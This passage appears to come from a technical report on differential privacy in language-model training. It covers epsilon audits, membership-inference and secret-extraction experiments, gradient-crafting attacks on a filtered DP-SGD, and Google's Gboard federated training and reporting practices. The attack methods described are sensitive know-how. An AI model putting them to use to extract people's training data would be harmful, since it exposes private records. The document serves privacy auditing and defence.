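4. Take the larger of ln((1 − FNR − δ)/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate. The true ε is at least this large, at the chosen level of confidence.

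The number of models trained limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. Suppose the company trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the attack never makes a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for each error rate still extends to about 1.8%, so the audit can show only that ε is at least 4.0. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind, again with no mistakes.

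Many auditors therefore use shortcuts. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe two common ones in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. One is to try many thresholds on the same models and keep the best. The other is to assume that the error rates follow a Gaussian curve, so that a few hundred models suffice. Both can inflate the audited ε, and neither is always formally valid.

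If the statistics are sound, an audited ε above the claimed value refutes the claim. A lower audited ε may mean that the attack was weak, the audit used too few models, or the true ε is smaller than claimed.

### Audits of shuffled training

The proofs on shuffling established that a shuffled run can have a much larger ε than the Poisson calculation gives. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap for published training settings and for real models. All their attackers see the model after every step and choose the gradient that the target record contributes, but they differ in how many other gradients they control:

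- The natural attacker controls only the target's gradient.
- The partially informed attacker also sets the gradient of the last record in each batch, pointing it the opposite way.
- The worst-case attacker sets every gradient in the dataset.

The attackers do not know which batch contains the target. They score each run by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outputs are with and without the target, averaged over every batch the target could be in.

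Training with worst-case gradients would produce a useless model, so Annamalai and colleagues simulated only the noisy sums, ten million times per setting. They took 101 combinations of settings from two earlier papers, one on image classifiers and one by Li and colleagues on fine-tuning language models. For two thirds of the combinations, the measured ε was substantially higher than the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. The table shows some of the largest gaps.

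| Dataset | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The gap between the claimed and measured ε is small for the CIFAR-10 run, which used a lot of noise and few steps per epoch, and large for the language models, which used little noise. For MNLI, the claimed ε limits the odds ratio to 20, while the measured ε allows about 340,000.

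Annamalai and colleagues then audited small networks trained on 10,000 records. On pictures of clothing, with batches of 100 and noise calibrated for a Poisson ε of 1, they measured an ε of 4.06 with the worst-case attacker and 3.55 with the partially informed attacker. With noise calibrated for ε = 4, they measured 6.43 and 5.78. The natural attacker's result was below the claimed ε in every setting, although the claim was false. With batches of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 1, the partially informed attacker's result was 0.96.

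Programming shortcuts widened the gap, even at very small ε. At a claimed ε of 0.1, shuffling only within a buffer of 1,000 of the 10,000 records raised the measured ε to 0.29, compared with 0.09 for full shuffling. Dividing the data into batches before shuffling the batches, which keeps the same records together, raised it to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this order of operations in about 290 public code files, 2.6% of those they compared, although these were for ordinary training.

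### The argument for a large epsilon

The natural attacker found nothing wrong because they could not control the other records in the batch. An attacker outside the company cannot control those records either, and usually does not know what they contain. This is the main argument for accepting an ε of 8 or more.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. Their attacker knows a pool of 2n records, such as the records of all the patients of a hospital, from which the n training records are drawn at random. The attacker also knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know for certain that any particular record is in the training data.

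Lowy and colleagues defined practical membership privacy (PMP) for this attacker. It limits the same ratio of probabilities as ordinary differential privacy, but averages over all the ways of drawing the data. If the PMP parameter is ε̃, the attacker guesses correctly at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)) of the time. Any procedure with pure ε-differential privacy has a PMP parameter of at most ε, and it can be smaller.

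They calculated the PMP parameter for two simple procedures. The first picks an answer at random from a short list, favouring those that fit the data well. With six records drawn from a normal distribution, an ε of 28.5 corresponded to a PMP parameter of 2.14, which limits the attacker to 89% correct guesses. With two extreme outliers in the pool, an ε of 10 corresponded to about 0.12, or 53% correct. The outliers help an attacker who knows all the other records far more than one who doesn't. The second procedure adds Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records. An ε of 10 for that pool corresponded to less than 0.9, or at most 71% correct.

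The improvement comes partly from the attacker's limited knowledge and partly from data that is easier to protect than the worst case. When records resemble one another, adding any one of them changes little. Lowy and colleagues conclude that an analyst who knows the data is homogeneous can use a larger ε.

Lowy and colleagues' results support the general argument but do not provide a limit for a trained language model. Their examples are tiny because the time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with n, and each example releases a single result, while DP-SGD releases thousands. PMP guarantees do not add up over releases as differential privacy guarantees do, because each release can reduce the attacker's uncertainty. PMP can also hold where differential privacy gives no protection, since they construct a procedure with a PMP parameter of ln 2 and no finite ε. They therefore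 recommend using PMP to interpret ε, not to replace differential privacy.

The worst-case limit is closer to what an attacker can learn when the attacker already knows a lot about the data. For example, a former employee of the company may have read most of the messages, and a customer's relative may know everything in a conversation except one reply.

### Secrets planted in text

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorised text, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted random secrets in the training text of language models. They measured memorisation by comparing the probability a model assigned to each secret with the probabilities it assigned to similar random sequences absent from the text. Models commonly memorised the secrets. Of the remedies tested, only differentially private training eliminated memorisation, with some loss of utility. The test assumes an attacker who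 knows the secret's format and can measure the probabilities the model assigns to candidates.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* tested how often a secret has to appear before an attacker can recover it. The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. Their attacker can query the model and knows the text that came before the secret, but cannot see the model's parameters or training data. An attack succeeds if the secret appears anywhere in the output.

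The table shows the percentage of secrets recovered when the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Model | Appearances | No privacy | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7 | 38.7 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 46.9 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1 | 40.8 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7 | 83.3 | 0 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8 | about 45 | 0 |

Without privacy, secrets that appeared more often were much easier to recover. In a separate test with the same 50 secrets at every frequency, the attack on Gemma-2-2B recovered none of the secrets that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times and 98% of those that appeared 50 times. Clipping delayed recovery in some models but didn't prevent it, and in Gemma-3 it increased recovery of secrets that appeared 50 times. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect secrets introduced later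 in ordinary fine-tuning.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attacker recovered none of the 800 secrets from any of the four models across three training runs, a total of 9,600 attempts. Sampling ten random answers per secret also recovered nothing. The attacker recovered nothing at ε = 3 or ε = 8 either, whether secrets appeared 1, 10 or 50 times. A separate membership test scored about 0.50 at all three values of ε, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raising ε from 3 to 8 would therefore not help this attacker.

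The ε = 5 guarantee alone does not explain this result, because by group privacy 50 copies of a secret have a combined ε of 250. The noise added to batches of only 64 examples stopped the models from learning the secrets, and the utility scores showed that it also stopped them from learning much of their intended tasks. These experiments do not show whether repeated secrets would stay hidden at the same ε with much larger batches.

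The study also found that a strong membership signal is a poor guide to which secrets an attacker can recover. In the models trained without noise, the membership score separated the planted secrets that the attacker recovered from the rest with an accuracy of 0.54 on the same scale, compared with 0.69 for the loss. A membership audit therefore does not replace an extraction test.

Planted secrets are also only a stand-in for real ones. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that the design of the secrets and the training conditions affect how much memorisation a test measures, and warns against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for natural records. A test can look reassuring because the planted secrets are hard to memorise.

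### Attacks improve

The case for a large ε rests on the failure of known attacks, but later attacks may succeed. In *Stolen Memories* (2019), an attacker with access to the model's parameters could still infer training-set membership for some models trained with differential privacy at large ε. The paper concludes that the practical benefits of a large ε cannot be taken for granted, and that differential privacy may be effective only when ε is small enough.

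Defences without a proof have fared worse. Modi and colleagues re-ran an attack on HAMP, a method that hides how confident a model is in its answers. The attack uses only the label the model predicts. It found 28.5% of the planted records at an FPR of 0.1%, which is more than a proven ε of 5 would allow.

Audits of plain DP-SGD give little reason to think that the proven ε is far too high. According to Modi and colleagues, the strongest published audits come within about 30% of the proven ε in a range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. Their own experiments, however, show that the audited ε can change enormously while the proven ε stays the same.

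Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD. After each pass over the data, it scores every remaining record, usually by gradient size, and drops the few highest-scoring records in each class. Over a whole run this removed at most 10% of the data. Each score depends only on the record and on the model, which is already private. They proved that two neighbouring datasets are still neighbours after both lose their top-scoring records, so the filter does not increase the proven ε.

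The table shows audits of small image classifiers with a proven ε of 10. The attacker chooses one training image and observes only the final model. Each audit used 400 models and the shortcuts described above.

| Planted image | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to resemble another class | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Given a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
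| Unlike the rest of the data | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter lowered accuracy by 1.5 points or less in 24 of the 25 combinations of model, dataset and ε tested. The filtered models appear almost perfectly private in audits, but the filter removes the kind of unusual record that auditors plant, so the audits may no longer measure the risk to the remaining records. Modi and colleagues checked some ordinary records and found no comparable exposure.

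A stronger attacker, who controls gradients directly and knows the filter's settings, reversed the result by planting two groups of gradients that cancel each other out. The filter removes one group and leaves the other exposed. The audited ε for the whole group of 1,100 records rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This does not contradict the proven ε of 10, which covers only one record. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with real images, so it may never threaten a company that keeps its gradients secret. They call the audited ε a "moving target" that future attacks can only raise.

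A low audited ε is useful evidence about the attacks tested, but it cannot justify a larger proven ε for a model that will stay public for years, because attackers can download the model now and apply better methods later.

### The same epsilon, different memorisation

Models with the same proven ε can memorise very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting σ each time to keep (ε, δ) the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best available gain in utility, so a model that had learned nothing could not count as private.

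The researchers trained GPT-2 models on about 33,000 Enron emails, where the secrets were details such as phone numbers. They then searched for the shortest prompt that would make the model produce each secret, which requires already knowing the secret. If a short prompt produces a long secret, the model itself stores most of the information. They also trained Llama-2 models on invented profiles of authors, where the secret was each author's genre, and asked the models which genre each author wrote in.

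At ε = 8, some Llama-2 7B models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned little about them. All the models compared had the same training data and privacy guarantee. The spread grew with ε, model size and the amount of data, and it was much larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same settings.

Hu and colleagues used regression and found that memorisation rose with the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size, and most with the learning rate. On the emails, compared with doubling the batch size, doubling the learning rate raised the score about four times as much, and doubling the number of steps raised it nearly three times as much. If the total number of examples processed stays the same, larger batches with fewer steps therefore lead to less memorisation.

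The usual advice for private training is to use larger batches, more steps and a higher learning rate, all of which improve utility at a fixed ε. In these experiments they also increased memorisation, so part of the utility gained from tuning these settings may come from the model memorising more of its training data, even though the reported ε has not changed.

One possible explanation is that the accountant assumes an observer who sees every noisy gradient, while the attacker here sees only the final model. The final model can reveal much less, by an amount that depends on the settings. For example, a tiny learning rate leaves the model almost unchanged, so it reveals almost nothing, but the learning rate does not enter the calculation of ε. Hu and colleagues looked for this effect by auditing the final models. The audited ε varied with the settings but had almost no correlation with memorisation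 (−0.13). It was much more closely related to utility, so the audit may have been too weak to settle the question.

Another explanation is that a single (ε, δ) pair describes only one point on a run's privacy curve. Hu and colleagues compared runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The longer runs had a smaller ε than the shorter ones when δ was below 10⁻⁶ and a larger ε when it was above. This matches McKenna and colleagues' finding that larger batches can make membership inference easier at the same reported ε.

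A flaw in the experiments could account for some of the spread. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated σ as if they had used Poisson sampling. They argued that this did not matter because they treated every model alike, but Annamalai and colleagues found that the gap in ε between the two methods ranges from almost nothing to a factor of four, depending on σ and the number of steps. Models with the same stated ε may therefore have had different true values. The flaw cannot explain the effect of the learning rate, which changes neither σ nor the sampling.

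These results make it risky to set a safe level of ε by testing. Suppose a regulator tests one model trained at ε = 8, finds that it reveals nothing, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. A model trained at ε = 6 with a higher learning rate would be approved but could memorise more than the tested model. The proven limit would hold for both models, but at ε = 6 it is too weak to prevent this.

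If the company compares two training methods at ε = 8 and one produces a model that writes better replies, the company cannot tell from ε whether that method is better or the model has only memorised more messages. To find out, it would have to run the same extraction tests on both models. At ε = 0.1 it would hardly need to ask, because the proven limit leaves almost no room for the two models to differ in what they reveal about any one message.

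## Deployed systems: the epsilon values organisations chose and how they report them

Most text models deployed with a published privacy guarantee have an ε far above 0.1. The best-documented case is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists more than 30 Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

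### The privacy unit is a phone

Google trained these models with federated learning, which keeps users' text on their phones. In each round the server sends the current model to about 6,500 phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own text, clips the resulting change in parameters and sends it back. The server sums the changes, adds noise and updates the model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, use the device as the privacy unit. They define neighbouring datasets by zero-out, which replaces everything one phone contributes with zeros. Someone with one phone gets user-level protection however much they type, but the protection is weaker for someone with two. People who share a phone get protection for everything they typed on it together. The guarantee does not cover the public web text on which Google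 pretrained the models.

### Why phones rule out Poisson sampling

Poisson sampling requires the server to include each phone in a round with a known probability. But a phone can take part only while it is charging and connected to an unmetered network, so the server has to choose from whichever phones are available at the time. The probability that a given phone joins a given round is therefore unknown, and the privacy accounting cannot include amplification by sampling.

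Google therefore uses DP-FTRL (follow-the-regularized-leader), which correlates the noise across rounds. The model after many rounds depends mainly on the sum of the updates, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any one round. With independent noise, the sum after 2,000 rounds has √2,000, or about 45, times the noise of a single round.

The original form of DP-FTRL builds each total from blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 rounds, and adds separate noise to each block. A total uses at most 11 blocks, so its noise is at most √11 times that of one block. A phone that joins once affects 11 blocks, one of each size, so each block needs √11 times as much noise for the same protection. The total therefore has at most 11 units of noise instead of 45. In each round the server adds only the change in the total's noise, so later rounds cancel much of the noise added earlier.

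If a phone rejoins training soon after taking part, both of its updates go into the same blocks, where they add up. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on how many rounds a phone can join and how far apart those rounds are. A timer on each phone enforces a minimum gap between them.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Google accounts for these runs with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which bounds the Rényi divergence at every order α by ρα. Here ρ is the slope of that line, whereas in RDP it was the bound at a single order. A Gaussian release without sampling satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/(2σ²). DP-FTRL doesn't use sampling, so its Rényi divergence doesn't have the jump that makes a straight line a poor fit for Poisson-sampled runs. A DP-FTRL run behaves like one large Gaussian release, so ρ fully describes its privacy guarantee.

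Mironov's conversion gives ε = ρα + ln(1/δ)/(α−1). The best order is 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), which yields

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)).

This upper bound gives ε ≈ 5.05 for ρ = 0.25 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, while the exact accountant that Xu and colleagues used gives 4.49.

The table shows four of their next-word models, all trained with a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round. The values in the last column come from treating each run as a single Gaussian release at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which reproduces the published conversions.

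| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.7 |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 11.2 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.4 |

Portugal has so few phones that the same ones must rejoin after about 130 rounds. The US has plenty of phones, but its timer let them rejoin after two days, compared with six days in Brazil and Spain.

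To get ε below 1, the team trained a new model for Brazil with more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone join at most two of the 2,000 rounds, which gave ε = 0.994. A better pattern of correlated noise, found by matrix factorisation, also lowered ε in Spain from 5.37 to 3.42 with no more phones per round. Xu and Zhang still describe ε ≤ 1 as challenging.

### Google's October 2026 system

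*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google announced in October 2026. The replacement trains inside trusted execution environments, which are processors that hide their memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running.

1. Google publishes the training program and the software that runs it in a public log.
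2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training text so that only the published program can use it, and uploads it once.
3. A separate group of trusted processors holds the decryption keys and releases them only to that program.
4. The program trains the model and releases only results with noise added.

An auditor can now read the program, whereas under the old system nobody outside Google could check that the server added the noise. To prevent an accounting error, the program can resume after a training crash only from the rounds since its last release. Otherwise it could release the same round twice with fresh noise, and the operator could average some of the noise away.

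The privacy gain comes from scheduling, because the uploads arrive before training starts and the program can space out each phone's turns as widely as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system let a phone join up to 8 rounds, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new one allows 3, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Reaching ρ = 0.232 now takes a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54. The program also uses more phones. For a Japanese model, the old system drew on 8.5 million phones in 38 days, and the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

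Google compared an English model from each system in a live test with 3.5 million devices per arm. The best new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. The 0.641 was recalculated assuming both models used the same noise mechanism, so a better mechanism does not explain the drop. Daly and colleagues report neutral results for typing speed and the share of words that users modified, but give no figures for either. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

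| | Production model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, by the formula | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, exact for one Gaussian release | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.75% |

Cutting ρ to a third lowers ε by less than half, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. As the last row shows, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could previously identify at most one phone in 40, and can now identify at most one in about 130.

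The system still gets no amplification by sampling, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads each round reads. If the program shuffled the uploads verifiably, or read more of them than it used, Google could claim a smaller ρ with the same noise. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. Raw text now leaves the phone in encrypted form, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

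### How organisations justify their epsilon

Google sorts its Gboard models by the three tiers in *How to DP-fy ML*. The paper calls ε ≤ 1 strong, ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and anything larger weak or no formal protection, and it advises choosing the tier with the lowest ε possible. The tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything one user contributed. A model trained at ε = 8 per message is therefore not in the middle tier if some customers sent 200 messages, and VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2 per sequence doesn't automatically place it there either.

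The argument for ε ≤ 1 is that the definition of differential privacy is then enough by itself, without assumptions about what an attacker knows. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that an ε this low often makes large models much worse and may be infeasible. Simple statistics are easier to release with an ε that low. Google's system for studying how people use AI features on their phones, introduced in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), releases noisy counts instead of a trained model. Google's slides for a 2026 USENIX conference list a user-level ε of 1 for one of the system's tasks, discovering labels.

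Practitioners choose single digits mainly because the models remain useful. In SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an article from a European project on synthetic health data, Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro give this as the reason for often using an ε of 5 to 10. Ponomareva and colleagues also appeal to precedent:

- Apple used an ε of 2 to 16 for each user's data from one day.
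- Facebook used 2 for one user-day of mobility data.
- Microsoft described an ε of 4 covering a user's contributions over six months.
- The US Census Bureau used 12.2 per person for demonstration data.

Precedent is weak support for choosing a particular ε. A daily ε of 2 can add up to 60 in a month, so the first two values are not comparable with a guarantee that covers a user's whole history. Gboard's was the only launched model with a stated guarantee that the guide could cite, and Zheng Xu worked on both the guide and Gboard. The Census Bureau is no longer a current example, because the US Commerce Department banned added noise from its statistics in June 2026 (Desfontaines, *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*). The department issued that order over accuracy and did not judge any ε unsafe.

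They also argue that the accountant overstates the risk when an organisation releases only the final model, because it assumes an observer who sees every intermediate model. This argument applies less to Gboard's federated training, which sent the intermediate models to participating phones.

Proponents of training with a very large ε argue that any finite value gives a team something to improve on, and that noise reduces memorisation even when the guarantee is meaningless. Ponomareva and colleagues cite one experiment where an ε as high as 10⁹ per example significantly reduced memorisation, and another where ε = 320 made extraction 15 times less successful. Google used noise for this purpose in 2020 in a Spanish Gboard model, with a finite guarantee in the weakest tier. Critics call such guarantees differential privacy in name only. Ponomareva and colleagues accept that an ε above 10 is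 not enough evidence that data is anonymous, and say a team may also need audits or data cleaning before release. Noise at this level is a reasonable safeguard against known attacks, but organisations should not cite the ε in promises to users.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for people who have to judge someone else's guarantee. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its product makes re-identification impossible, and says the lack of standards makes such claims hard to evaluate.

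### One number for the whole privacy curve

Even when organisations report ε and δ accurately, comparing their ε values can be misleading if the δ values differ. For example, a Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Teams usually set δ based on the size of their dataset, so two papers can easily use different values.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) propose in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that the shift μ from the Gaussian approximation be reported as a guarantee instead of an estimate. A run satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as detecting that shift in one normally distributed number. A smaller μ always means more privacy, and no δ is needed. The two releases above have μ = 1.26 and 1.31.

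Gomez and colleagues compute μ from an exact accountant, so that it never understates the privacy loss:

1. Calculate the lowest false-negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false-positive rate.
2. Find the smallest μ whose own curve is nowhere above that one.
3. Measure the gap between the curves, which they call the regret. If it is below 0.01, μ overstates the best attacker's advantage by at most two percentage points.

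Their example is an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and a sampling rate of 0.33, which gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its μ is 1.57, with a regret of about 0.001. At a 10% false-positive rate, this μ limits the attacker to a 61% true-positive rate, while the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow 99.95%. Kulynych gives a plainer account in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a 2026 guest post on Damien Desfontaines's blog.

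The method suits Gboard very well. For a Gaussian release μ = √(2ρ), so the new English model has μ ≈ 0.66 and the production model has μ ≈ 1.13. The method suits low-noise sampled training much less. Under Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb, regret is below 0.01 when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps, so the rule doesn't cover the company's run at σ = 1. For VaultGemma, the smallest μ that covers the published (ε, δ) pair is 0.33, which allows an attacker an advantage of 13 points. At the inferred sampling rate, the attacker's true maximum advantage is about 2 points.

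A μ-GDP guarantee limits the Rényi divergence to αμ²/2 at every order α, but the divergence of any Poisson-sampled run approaches the unsampled value, Tα/(2σ²), at orders beyond the jump. A μ that held at every error rate would therefore have to be at least √T/σ, which is 4.8 for the image classifier. The classifier's μ of 1.57 is valid only down to some extremely small error rate. This hardly matters for real attacks, but a careful report should state the rate.

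When μ fits the privacy curve poorly, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest description available, such as a table of the whole curve, alongside the usual ε.

### What a report must state

Two values of ε are comparable only if the teams disclose how they got them. The table lists the minimum they need to disclose, filled in for the company's run at σ = 1.

| Item | The company's entry | Why it matters |
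|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One message | A customer with 200 messages gets weaker protection than the ε suggests |
| Neighbouring relation | One message added or removed | The same ε under replace-one is about twice as strong |
| δ | 10⁻⁵ | Gboard's new English model has ε ≈ 4.1 at 10⁻¹⁰ but 2.7 at 10⁻⁵ |
| Sampler actually used | Poisson, q = 0.01 | Shuffling once and reusing the order would give 17.9 |
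| Accountant, with σ and steps | Rényi, σ = 1, 1,000 steps, ε = 2.11 | An exact accountant gives about 1.8 |
| Tuning runs on private data | None | Ten trials would raise ε to 6.7 |

*How to DP-fy ML* has a longer checklist that also includes who must be trusted, which outputs the guarantee covers, and whether the code is public. A team that shuffled its data but assumed Poisson sampling in its privacy accounting should say so and also report an ε calculated without amplification.

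Xu and colleagues completed this checklist for Gboard. Their entry on data use shows why the checklist is useful, because it discloses that the guarantee covers a single training run and excludes both the tuning runs and the use of evaluation metrics and live tests to choose which version of the model to launch. They did little tuning because the best learning rate and clipping norm were much the same across languages, but a reader can't calculate an ε from that description. Daly and colleagues note that the trusted program in the October 2026 system could run the search for good settings itself, and since that program is public, an auditor could then check how many trials it allows.
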